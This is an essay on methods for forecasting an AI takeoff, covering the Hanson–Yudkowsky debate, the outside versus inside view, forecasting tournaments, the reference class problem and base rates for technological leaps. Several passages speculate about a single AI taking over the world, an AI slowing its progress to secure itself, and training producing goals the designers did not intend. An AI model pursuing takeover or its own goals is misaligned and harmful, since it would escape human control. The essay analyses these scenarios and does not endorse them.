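In 2013 Yudkowsky restated his case using an idea from economics. While the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation, economists observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, a trade-off known as the Phillips curve. When the Federal Reserve gave up that effort in order to push unemployment lower, employers and workers began to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. By the 1970s the country had both high inflation and high unemployment. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that such a curve can't predict the effect of a new policy, because the policy changes the behaviour that produced the curve. He proposed modelling things that stay the same when the policy changes, such as people's preferences, the available technology and the limits on resources, and working out from these what people will do.

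Yudkowsky treated Moore's law like the Phillips curve, as a pattern produced by underlying causes, in this case how hard each further improvement in chips is and how fast researchers gain knowledge. He imagined a critic objecting that anyone can count transistors, but nobody has measured "difficulty" or "knowledge", and that other invented quantities would give other answers. He replied by asking whether the critic still expected the researchers who think a million times faster to need eighteen months for each doubling. This is a persuasive argument for faster progress, but it doesn't measure either quantity, so the critic's objection still applies to any numerical forecast.

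Lucas's argument gives a reason to distrust an old curve in new conditions, but not to believe any particular deeper model. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and that curves nobody can observe directly leave a lot of room for error.

Yudkowsky still thought he could tell which way Hanson's forecast was wrong. In Hanson's model, an economy of emulations grew mainly by adding workers. Yudkowsky argued that faster, larger and better-designed minds would each matter more than extra minds, and would each push growth above Hanson's estimate. Hanson read a draft and replied that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean thinking it negligible, since every model leaves something out. Yudkowsky agreed in general, but said that the omissions here all biased the result in the same direction.

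### What the causal story leaves out

Readers of the 2008 post found things missing from Yudkowsky's own model. One, whom he addressed as Russell, pointed out that engineers already used computers to design and check the next generation of chips. Each generation needed more machine help to keep the doubling time the same, because the easy improvements had already been made. Russell wrote that nobody had foreseen this, and that people who bet against the graph, such as Ted Nelson with his Xanadu project, had fared badly. He concluded that the graph was still the best guide, even sixty years ahead. Yudkowsky said he did not know how to resolve the disagreement systematically.

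Russell was right that the engineers had never worked at a constant speed. Some of the feedback Yudkowsky expected was already part of the trend, so a moderate increase in machine help might not bend it at all. We would need data to tell whether trends have bent since AI began doing research. Russell's objection has less force against the extreme case, because throughout the record people still did, at human speed, whatever the computers could not.

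Other commenters raised the question of motive. One attributed Moore's law to competition. Chipmakers spend whatever it takes to stay slightly ahead of their rivals, and an AI without rivals might run for a hundred years on the chips it started with. Another suggested that a dominant AI might slow down to make sure of its own safety. Yudkowsky had said he would be "downright indignant" if a superintelligence made slower progress than human engineers. Both are ordinary ways for that to happen, even if the AI is as able as he supposed. His argument holds up well as a claim about how fast the researchers could work, but it took for granted that they would want better chips, which is partly why it looked so lopsided.

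### No record to check

Another reader, Tim, complained that forecasts without dates can never fail. If someone predicts that people will upload their minds into computers and nobody has by 2060, the forecaster can say it just hasn't happened yet. Yudkowsky called this an obvious problem, but said he could not conjure numbers out of thin air and should not pretend to know when AI would start improving itself. A third commenter answered that he had to act on some estimate anyway, since a person who expects self-improving AI next year should behave very differently from one who expects it in 2100.

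Part of this complaint doesn't apply to his Moore's law forecast, because the forecast is conditional. It would be wrong if machines that think far faster than people did all the research and chips improved no faster than before. But nobody could test it until the event he wanted to forecast was happening, which would be too late to be of much use.

Past successes could have supported the method, and Yudkowsky thought it would be interesting to see who had won when a trend pointed one way and lopsided causal reasoning the other. But he found it hard to think of a case and allowed that he might not know enough history. Russell's examples don't qualify, because human engineers remained the cause of progress throughout. The Phillips curve is probably such a case. In the late 1960s the economists Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that the trade-off would not last once people came to expect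 inflation, and they were right. But a single case found by looking for a success is weak evidence of how often such reasoning fails. For the outside view, psychologists have at least counted how often students miss their own deadlines.

In 2017 Yudkowsky returned to the subject because he thought people were overusing the outside view. He described three conversations, two of them with start-up founders. One founder wanted to show users a first version of his product as soon as possible, and did not think it worth predicting whether they would want it. The other expected his company to grow no larger than the average firm in a related industry, although Yudkowsky thought its customers had quite different needs. In Yudkowsky's view, these people had become afraid to have a theory at all. He wanted them to build a model, use it to make a prediction before looking at the result, and drop the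 model if the prediction failed.

This is good advice for a start-up, which hears from its customers within months. Yudkowsky warned that his account of the conversations was unfair and biased. He also granted that the average person might do better without big theories, because most people are bad at abandoning them. Learning to avoid rationalizing had taken him a decade, he said, but he would still rather see twenty people fail painfully until one of them learned the skill. That makes sense for training forecasters, but it doesn't help anyone who must decide today which of the twenty to believe.

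A commenter on *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge*, a sympathetic LessWrong post about his method, made a similar complaint. The commenter wrote that in later debates about AI, Yudkowsky kept telling people that they had not done the homework and that he could not tell them what it was, which amounted to "Trust me." The post's author replied that people could check a principle by asking which successful theories it is supposed to summarize, whether they can really derive those theories from it, and whether it rules out a good share of the possible answers to new problems. The author admitted that this takes a lot of work.

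The two sides of that discussion also disagreed about Einstein, whom Yudkowsky liked to cite as an example of reaching the right theory with little data. A commenter, relying on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, said that Einstein had spent more than a year on the wrong track while working on general relativity, and that his failure to match Mercury's observed orbit helped him correct course. The post's author replied that Einstein had still used reasoning to narrow an enormous range of theories to very few. Both can be true, and together they suggest that theorists can narrow the options by reasoning and then find their mistakes through observation. In 2008, forecasters of AI takeoff had no comparable observation to check their theories against.

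### From faster progress to a single AI

Even if the Moore's law argument is right, it mainly counts against Kurzweil. Hanson also expected growth to become many times faster once machines could do human work. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single AI would get far ahead of everyone else.

That requires knowing how quickly a project's gains feed back into further gains, and how quickly its rivals could copy them or catch up, which are quantitative questions. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that puts most of its effort into improving itself would either stall or improve very rapidly, depending on whether it was above some threshold. But where the threshold lies and how many projects would cross it at about the same time are also quantitative questions, and he had said that his understanding supported only loose, qualitative conclusions.

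## The case for combining the two views

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about outside views on a mailing list three years before the debate. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that an outside view needs cases almost as alike as repeated rolls of one die. He thought no past event was similar enough to AI to support a forecast of when it would arrive. Hanson (2005) replied in the same thread that people can usefully compare cases that are much less alike.

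If similarity can be looser or tighter, the two views differ only by degree, as Hanson said in 2010. On his continuum, forecasters near the outside end use concepts about surface features that many people already know to be useful, while those near the inside end use concepts about a thing's internal workings and longer chains of inference. Yudkowsky had complained in *Outside view as conversation-halter* that Hanson treated his series of growth rates as enough and any further argument as suspect. Hanson thought this unfair, since he had spent years answering those arguments.

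Hanson's standard of well-grounded concepts can favor an inside view, such as a chemist's prediction that hemlock will kill, over an outside view that compares AI with a few vaguely similar events. Hanson suggested discussing the reliability, ambiguity and track record of each concept, including "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky did not object to this wording, but he still thought that agriculture implies little about self-improving AI once one lists the actual events without labels. They had come closer on how to argue but still had no procedure for turning both kinds of evidence into a forecast.

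### Base rate first, then adjustment

Forecasting tournaments offer such a procedure. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won a contest that the research agency of the US intelligence services ran from 2011 to 2015. Its volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test by a certain date. Some first took a training module that lasted less than an hour and eventually included a ten-item checklist. The first item is to find comparison classes (reference classes) and calculate base rates. The second is to look for information, and the third is to adjust the forecast and explain why.

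For example, a later tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile between 20 June and 30 September 2019. Suppose it had done so in a quarter of comparable periods. A forecaster would start at 25%, go down to perhaps 15% because the last such launch was in 2017, then go back up to 20% because the country tested short-range missiles in May. One tournament participant reasoned instead that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored, which may be true but doesn't provide a starting probability.

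### What the tournaments found

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, randomly assigned forecasters to the training or a control group in each of the four years. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the sum of the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A 70% forecast of an event that then happens scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Training improved scores by 6 to 11%.

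That is good evidence for the training as a whole, but weaker evidence for base rates. In the first year, one group learned about base rates, while another learned to challenge their assumptions, identify the main causes at work and imagine best and worst cases. The base-rate group improved by 10% and the other group by 11%. The researchers merged the two modules from the second year on, so they never found out whether one would have worked better over time.

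In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick which items of the checklist they had used, and those who ticked comparison classes tended to be more accurate. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, called this evidence "far from decisive", because people are poor at reporting how they reached a judgment. They trained a program to recognise comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations. Use of comparison classes correlated with accuracy at 0.18 among 485 forecasters in a 2019 tournament, and at 0.32 in the Good Judgment data, which cover 1,948 combinations of forecaster and year. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in accuracy associated with using comparison classes, about 3% and 10%.

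The program's ratings were rough, correlating with those of human readers at 0.52. It also gave higher scores to longer explanations, though the use of comparison classes still predicted accuracy better than length did. Weighing conflicting considerations correlated with accuracy about as strongly as citing precedents did (0.20 and 0.28). These results fit the idea that good forecasters use both views, but correlations can't show that either habit made them good.

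AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists fifteen things associated with success in forecasting, in rough order of importance and confidence. Past performance in the same broad field is first, expertise in the subject is sixth, and the outside view is twelfth.

All of this evidence concerns the near future. Questions stayed open for between several weeks and a little over a year, averaging 97 days in the 2019 tournament. Of that tournament's 399 questions, 279 were about politics and international relations and 15 were about technology, such as whether two telecom companies would announce a merger. Tournaments on AI came later. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, advised companies not to put effort into predictions that seem impossible.

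*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined longer forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, though not on every topic. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance, whereas a sudden takeoff would be a rapid change.

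### Several outside views, then a correction

Luke Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) proposes that when no single reference class fits well, forecasters should use several, weight them by relevance, combine the results, and only then adjust with an inside view. Muehlhauser took up Yudkowsky's complaint that people who rely on one class claim to know too much, for example that the economy will double in a month to a year in the next growth mode.

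Muehlhauser's example is choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Online reviews are one outside view, a friend's opinion is another, and the diner's usual liking for Asian food is a third. Together they favour a particular Thai restaurant. But suppose the diner has just eaten a fruit containing miraculin, a molecule that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. None of the outside views reflects this, so the diner should use what is known about the molecule and expect to enjoy the meal less. He also recommended saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that somebody chose the reference class.

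Muehlhauser also described a case in which causal reasoning seemed to forecast better than extrapolating a trend, the kind of case Yudkowsky had struggled to find in 2008. The speed of individual processors had climbed steadily for decades. Reasoning about energy use and heat suggested that the climb would stop around 2005, and it stopped in 2004. A commenter suspected hindsight and asked whether anybody had predicted this beforehand. A researcher working for Muehlhauser then checked the chip industry's published roadmaps. The researcher found accurate early warnings about problems that nobody yet knew how to solve, but no example of anyone predicting that these problems would actually stop progress. The roadmaps from 2001 to 2005 still gave speeds that turned out much too high, although they labeled these figures as targets. Engineers who understood the parts very well therefore knew where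 the trend might break, but it isn't clear that they forecast the break.

### What people call the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky's evidence for the outside view was about reference classes. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people had since stretched the term to cover much else. He had earlier reviewed the tournament research and recommended the outside view, but he later changed his mind about the term, though not about reference classes. Someone had told him that any attempt to understand an AI takeoff must use the outside view because no one has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs.

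He listed eight things that he had heard people call the outside view. The support for them varies a great deal:

| Practice | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-class forecasting | Budgeting a road from the overruns on 172 others | The experiments on missed deadlines, and the tournament correlations |
| Extrapolating a trend | Dating advanced AI from the growth of world output | The tournament training recommended it with caution, but nobody tested it separately |
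| Blending several methods by feel | Giving a convincing model only 50% weight | Tetlock's better political forecasters tended to combine approaches; Kokotajlo knew of no support for intuitive weights |
| Correcting for a bias | Adding years because enthusiasts expect AI too soon | Good if a reference class sets the size of the correction, but not if the forecaster guesses it |
| Deferring to many people | Expert surveys, market prices | AI Impacts lists combining many people's judgments among the things associated with success |
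| Distrusting strange ideas | Doubting AI forecasts because they sound like science fiction | Kokotajlo offers none |
| Starting from a low prior probability | Calling an event unlikely before looking at details | The same as for reference classes if the prior comes from one, otherwise none |
| One particular model of when AI will arrive, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra | Quoting its dates as the outside view | None from the reference-class research |

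Kokotajlo also listed things that people call the inside view, such as having a detailed causal model, using expertise or trusting a few well-informed people. Cotra's model is on both lists. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" he came across involved a reference class, and he thought the other uses benefited from the good reputation of reference classes. He wanted people to name the practice they were using, but not to give up any of them, because he thought each had its place, even distrust of strange ideas.

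Readers of Kokotajlo's post disagreed about whether to drop the term "outside view". One reviewer found the broad distinction useful and thought people should give up a word only temporarily, as an exercise for recalling what it means. Kokotajlo called this more moderate advice very sensible but stood by his own. Another reviewer kept both "inside view" and "outside view" because they separate looking for mechanisms from looking for patterns, but agreed that calling Hanson's series of growth modes the outside view made the reasoning sound stronger than it was.

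Kokotajlo describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, where the cases may be few and not very similar. Hanson's forecast relies on two to four transitions, so it is closer to an analogy, or to extrapolating a trend, than to the road budget example. It may still be the best available starting point, but studies of students and tournaments don't give it much support.

### Averaging two models of takeoff

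People who accept that both views have merit often average them. Kokotajlo met forecasters who used some outside-view methods, added inside-view methods if they felt expert enough, and averaged the results with weights chosen by intuition. He admitted having done this himself, and said the method was not a recommendation from Tetlock or the forecasting tournaments.

We can combine the two views using the odds that Hanson gave in 2008 for a sudden takeover by one AI. Suppose these were exactly 1% for him and 10% for Yudkowsky, and let *w* be the weight on Yudkowsky's model. The combined probability, in percent, is 10*w* + 1 × (1 − *w*) = 1 + 9*w*. The last column of the table below uses 50% for Yudkowsky's model, because 10% was only a lower bound.

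| Weight on Yudkowsky's model | If his model gives 10% | If his model gives 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| 25% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 25.5% |
| 75% | 7.8% | 37.8% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 45.1% |

In each column, the answer changes by a factor of about five to eight as the weight goes from 10% to 90%. The answer also depends on the method of averaging. Some forecasters average odds instead of probabilities, by multiplying them and taking the square root. Probabilities of 1% and 10%, or odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, then combine to odds of about 1 to 30, or 3.2%, instead of 5.5%. If Hanson's figure were 0.1%, the ordinary average would fall only to 5.05%, but the average of the odds would fall to about 1%.

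Muehlhauser's diner can choose weights by remembering which sources predicted good meals before. A commenter on his post described machine learning research in which blending several models worked better than assuming one model is right and trying to identify it. Blending suits takeoff forecasts because Hanson and Yudkowsky could each be partly right. But the researchers had data to test their blends against, and nobody has a record of takeoffs, so whoever sets the weights has to judge which model is more believable, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about originally.

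A forecaster who reports only 5.5% also hides why the two models differ. In remarks reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advised trying more than one reference class and thinking more if the answers disagree. One way to do this is to break the forecast into parts. Suppose, for illustration, that both men gave a 50% chance that an AI project could improve itself fast enough to pull far ahead, but Yudkowsky gave a 20% chance that its rivals would then fail to copy it in time, and Hanson gave 2%. Multiplying gives 10% for Yudkowsky and 1% for Hanson, so their entire disagreement would be about copying. Researchers could then study how quickly firms copy one another's software.

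Participants in a discussion under the post *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* made a similar point. One objected that weighting whole worldviews treats each as a black box. Another agreed that looking inside each worldview works better when people can do it, but asked where they should spend their limited effort. The table partly answers this question. A policy that makes sense at both 1% and 10% doesn't depend on the weights, so the effort is better spent on decisions that would change between those values.

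## Which past events resemble the arrival of advanced AI

Muehlhauser advised forecasters to weight several reference classes by relevance, but they still need a way to judge relevance. Any event belongs to many classes, and the base rates in those classes can differ. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which the nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated with invented numbers. In his example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be correct, but they support opposite predictions for John Smith, who is English and has tuberculosis.

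The problem most obviously affects frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens within a class. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects every account of probability that offers real guidance. For example, people who treat probability as degree of belief avoid the problem if they accept any consistent set of beliefs, but then they can't help Smith choose between 10% and 90%. If they add that beliefs should match observed frequencies, they have to choose a class in which to measure those frequencies.

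Hájek thought that part of the reference class problem could be dissolved. Smith has one chance of improving given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and the two don't conflict. But Hájek conceded that Smith still has to decide which one to act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that choosing a definition of probability doesn't settle which facts should shape an estimate about one person.

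Forecasters of AI takeoff are worse off than Smith, because they don't have even two well-measured rates to choose between. They also want to know two things, how fast a takeoff would be and whether one party would end up with everything, and a past event may be a good guide to only one.

### Four events from the 2008 debate

Hanson compared advanced AI with farming, industry and Engelbart's team, and Yudkowsky compared it with the first molecule that copied itself and with the human brain.

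| Past event | Why it seems similar | How fast it was | Did one party take everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry | Growth suddenly sped up | Each transition took less time than the old economy needed to double | No, because others could copy the methods |
| Engelbart's team | A small group used its tools to improve its tools | Slow, with the ideas spreading over decades | No, the team lost most of its funding |
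| The first replicator | A new kind of search began | It took billions of years to lead to humans | Yes, all known life descends from it |
| The human brain | Thought began to outpace natural selection | About two million years, which is short for evolution | Largely, since one species came to dominate |

Hanson's interest in Engelbart came from the general idea that tools often help people improve other tools, which sometimes help improve the first ones in turn. When this loop is short and the help is strong, a whole set of tools can improve quickly together. Hanson thought that these bursts usually end soon, and that no more than three in history had been large enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

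Engelbart published his plan for such a set of tools in 1962 and then led a skilled team that worked on it for years. Hanson asked what odds would have been reasonable for this team "taking over the world". The team's tools did not seem to make it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought that most gains are small and come from many people, so he doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He asked why a small team of AI minds should be any more worrying.

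Engelbart is only one case, which Hanson picked because it came closest to the plan he wanted to question. Hanson's stronger evidence was that he could not recall any small team that had suddenly gained power by rapidly improving its own tools. But in past teams that improved their own tools, people still did the thinking, and Yudkowsky expected the speed-up to come from replacing human thinking. He called the comparison of Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He also asked what distinguished Engelbart from the two earlier occasions on which, in his view, something had taken over the world.

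One of those occasions was the origin of life. In a post reprinted in the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky argued that for nine billion years the universe had contained no cumulative search. A star that burned longer than others did not pass on its characteristics to new stars. Then a molecule formed that made copies of itself. If it had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of forming by accident and made 10¹⁰ copies, someone sampling things at random would find the pattern with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, which is still tiny. Yudkowsky thought it mattered far more that some of the copies contained errors, and that some of the errors made better replicators, which then produced errors of their own. If someone had replaced several tons of early life with a few modern cells, evolution would have leapt ahead by billions of years, even though there was less living matter.

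Yudkowsky used this history to argue that no earlier trend could have revealed what was coming, and that an observer would have needed to picture the causes. He added that he might not have managed it himself. Hanson accepted the history, except that he thought life had probably begun before Earth existed.

The first replicator is a poor guide to how fast AI would take off, and Yudkowsky said he would compare AI with the dawn of life only to judge how large an event it would be. It is also a doubtful guide to who would win. As he pointed out, nothing else in the universe was searching for improvements at the time, so there was nothing to share or trade them with. An advanced AI would appear among governments, firms and probably other AI systems, all already trying to improve things.

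Yudkowsky also chose both of his events because a takeover had happened. Estimating how often a new kind of search leads to a takeover requires counting the failed attempts too, and Engelbart's might be one. Nobody can make that count for the origin of life, since any failed replicators would have left no trace.

### Comparing features

Hanson took a more useful approach in another post, listing features that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be smaller when competitors buy from one another, use common standards or can find out what the others are doing. He also repeated his view that early adopters gain less of an advantage than they once did, mainly because information now leaks more easily.

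Yudkowsky agreed with every feature on the list and added some of his own, including how quickly a competitor can use its output to produce more. He thought this feature and the advantage from past wins explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more of that cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

This exchange made more progress than the comparisons of whole events. Both men accepted that leaks shrink a leader's advantage and that cumulative gains increase it, so they disagreed only about how strong each effect would be for AI. But they had chosen to consider leaks and cumulative gains by thinking about what causes a lead to grow or shrink.

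### Reference class tennis

A year after the debate, taw (2009), a pseudonymous LessWrong member, described the difficulty of choosing a reference class in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*. He started from Hanson's remark that mainstream scientists are usually right and contrarians usually wrong, which implies that people should believe climate scientists. But taw also put climate scientists in the class of "highly politicized science", where he thought mainstream views were wrong far more often, and in the class of scientific predictions of doom, which he thought had almost always failed. He saw no clear criterion for choosing among the three classes.

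Several commenters disputed taw's account of the record. One pointed out that the predictions of overpopulation and oil shortage he had in mind were popular in the media but had never been a scientific consensus. Another thought that choosing a reference class was less of a puzzle. A person who meets a bear could class it with land mammals, most of which are harmless, or with large predators, most of which are not, and would have no trouble deciding which class is relevant. taw joked that carnivores were an even safer class, since most are tiny insects, and suggested animals bigger than himself. People can choose the right class for a bear because they already know how bears behave, but forecasters of AI lack comparable knowledge of their subject.

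Yudkowsky commented that many disputes of this kind end in "reference class tennis", as each side responds with its own preferred comparison. His habit was to stop comparing and examine how the thing itself works. A reader replied that this is often impractical because, for example, a sixteen-year-old in a classroom can't check how many protons are in an atom of gold and has to decide whose word to take.

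taw, for his part, thought that even a fairly bad reference class was far more reliable than the best inside view people could realistically achieve. He asked whether any evidence showed that Yudkowsky's loose causal reasoning did better than chance. Hanson was sceptical of it too. He proposed collecting old disputes, recording what each style of reasoning had suggested at the time and who turned out to be right, and then testing which styles worked.

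In January 2010 taw extended his argument to AI. He put belief in the singularity (the sudden transformation that superhuman AI is supposed to bring) in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky put taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, and gave that class 0% as well. Other commenters noted that industry had brought a new world. Both figures depended on how the class was worded, and neither man had listed the cases in his class.

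*Outside view as conversation-halter*, Yudkowsky's longer reply, is about when a forecaster can justifiably stop gathering arguments. In his example, a student plans to finish her homework eight days early. She planned to finish each of her last three assignments nine or ten days early, but finished them only one or two days early. We can predict that she will finish about one day early and ignore her reasons why this time is different, because we have many past cases that resemble hers as closely as they resemble each other. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

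Yudkowsky argued that Hanson's growth eras were not repeated cases of the same kind, as homework assignments are, and that experiments on homework could not show that a forecaster should consider only those eras. He complained that the label "outside view" lent the prestige of those experiments to forecasts in areas where nobody had tested the method. He offered a class of his own, "huge changes in the nature of the optimization game", which contained the origin of life and the beginning of human design. He then declined to rely on it, because people could tell which past event was the right comparison only after the outcome, too late to help a forecaster. If one AI took over, they would compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy accelerated, they would compare that to farming, and if nothing happened, to a failed prophecy.

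In the comments, Hanson suggested that the obvious outside view of a meeting with aliens was the record of earlier contacts. Yudkowsky asked why he shouldn't instead extrapolate a trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, and so expect extremely peaceful aliens. He thought Hanson reasoned in much the same way when he expected AIs to trade with people. So people who agree on the list of past cases can still disagree about whether to use their average or their trend.

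The barrel test is a good rule for deciding when to stop arguing, but it does less to exclude Hanson's growth eras than Yudkowsky supposed. Animal brains, farming and steam engines are so different from one another that AI may differ from them no more than they differ from each other. A reference class that mixed should produce a very wide forecast, and Yudkowsky wanted Hanson to admit that uncertainty.

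### How often technologies jump

Researchers at AI Impacts, a project that studies how advanced AI might arrive, wanted a larger reference class than four eras or two takeovers. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined how often a technology suddenly leaps ahead of its trend.

The researchers measured each leap in years. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, somebody reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and only 5 had passed, so the leap is 95 years. The researchers counted leaps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. They also judged by eye whether the earlier trend was clear enough for each leap to stand out, and called the leaps that did "robust".

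They examined 38 trends and found 88 leaps, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced all of these. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship
- the first two transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
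- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at over 90 kelvin

What base rate this supports depends on what one counts.

| Way of counting large, robust leaps | Rate |
|---|---|
| Trends that had at least one | 32% |
| New data points that were one | 1.4% |
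| Leaps per trend per year, averaged over trends | 0.1% |
| Share of all progress that came from them | 14% |

At 0.1% a year, the chance of such a leap in any twenty years is about 2%. But someone who expects AI to make several centuries' worth of progress in those twenty years would probably prefer the 14% figure, because it is based on progress instead of time. So the reference class problem remains even if everyone agrees on the 38 trends.

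All of these rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends they thought might contain leaps. They describe the result as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate, quicker check that found big leaps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that about a third of these would survive closer study, or 4 out of 50 (8%), and thought even that might be too high.

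The size of a leap also depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of steady exponential growth in ship size. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

The Atlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a leap. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't fly far enough to compete with ships for the crossing record. When their range became long enough in 1919, they broke the record at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Grace thinks someone who watched rocket speeds could have foreseen the missile's leap in the same way. That forecaster would have needed both the trend and an understanding of why it was about to matter.

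Of the past cases, people worried about AI cite nuclear weapons most often. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace lists possible reasons for the jump, including a new source of energy, enormous spending, and a chain reaction that needs a minimum amount of material. It was not clear that nuclear explosives were any cheaper for the same effect.

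The study covered two trends in AI, the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rates in an image-recognition contest. Neither had a leap of even ten years, but Grace says two trends are not many. Of all 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a leap. This may matter more for takeoff because a leap may signal faster progress to come, although Grace calls the link a quick observation that somebody should check.

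Leaps of this kind fall far short of foom. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. A trend line doesn't show who profits from a leap. In a related page on AI, AI Impacts concludes that large leaps appear to be rare, then examines reasons why AI might be an exception. One is the argument that little evolutionary time separates humans from other hominids, yet humans have been vastly more successful. A forecaster who starts from a count of inventions and then accepts that argument has returned to one of Yudkowsky's comparisons for a causal reason.

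### Electricity, the Aztecs and space probes

Many of the comparisons people now use come from two 2025 publications. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the world as those technologies did, over decades and with people and institutions staying in control.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the electric factory. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. Large gains came decades later, after firms had redesigned their buildings around electric power, reorganised the work and trained people to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from the adoption of those products, which they expect to be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If AI follows this pattern,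 many firms would share the gains and no single system would take over.

The comparison with electricity is persuasive for technologies that depend on people reorganising around them. Electric motors could not redesign a factory, but if AI systems could do most of the redesigning, the history of electricity would be a weaker guide to how long adoption takes. Laws, customers and physical construction would still cause delays. Whether electricity or something faster is the better comparison therefore depends on whether AI will do most of the work of adapting to AI, and we can't learn that from the history of electricity.

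In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training does not reliably give an AI the goals its designers want. They compare training with natural selection, which favoured people who ate energy-rich food and produced people who like ice cream. They compare humanity with the Aztecs, who could not have foreseen guns when Spanish ships appeared. They also compare making a superhuman AI safe with launching space probes and running nuclear reactors, where engineers may be unable to correct a mistake in time.

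Each of these comparisons illustrates one mechanism, and none gives a base rate. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's refusal in 2008 to extrapolate from the origin of life. The lack of a base rate also makes the comparisons hard to test, because a reader who rejects one can't tell how much the conclusion should change. Local allies and smallpox also helped the Spanish, for instance, so their victory is weak evidence of what better technology alone can do.

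### Can a rule choose the class?

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A commenter on taw's post similarly suggested taking the overlap of all the proposed classes. For John Smith, the overlap is English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira. For AI, it would be events in which a small group improved its own tools, a new kind of search began and the world economy was already industrial, but no past event meets all three conditions.

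Even when a narrow class contains some cases, a forecaster has to choose which features define it. Smith could also be classed by birthday or favourite colour. With enough cases, statistical methods can find which features are worth including, even if nobody understands why. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a 2025 paper, argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem for this reason, but that purely statistical tools can't solve it for a single prediction.

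taw suggested that people could agree on the class in advance, as planners do when they forecast the cost of public projects. This prevents tennis, because nobody can switch classes after seeing the answer. But it works best when the parties don't yet know which class favours whom. Everybody who argues about takeoff already knows that farming suggests many winners and the first replicator suggests one. Hanson's proposed survey of old disputes would help to show which habits of reasoning deserve trust, but its users would still have to decide which of those disputes resemble the one about AI.

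The remaining option is to choose the reference class openly, using causal reasoning. *The propensity theory* (2007), a paper on chances in single cases, proposes to solve the reference class problem with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models, in which the features that matter are those that influence the outcome. Yudkowsky made the same point informally in 2008. He argued that anyone who groups AI with farming and industry has already used causal reasoning to draw the boundary, even if they take an outside view afterwards. Hanson again answered that growth economists had already tested his concepts.

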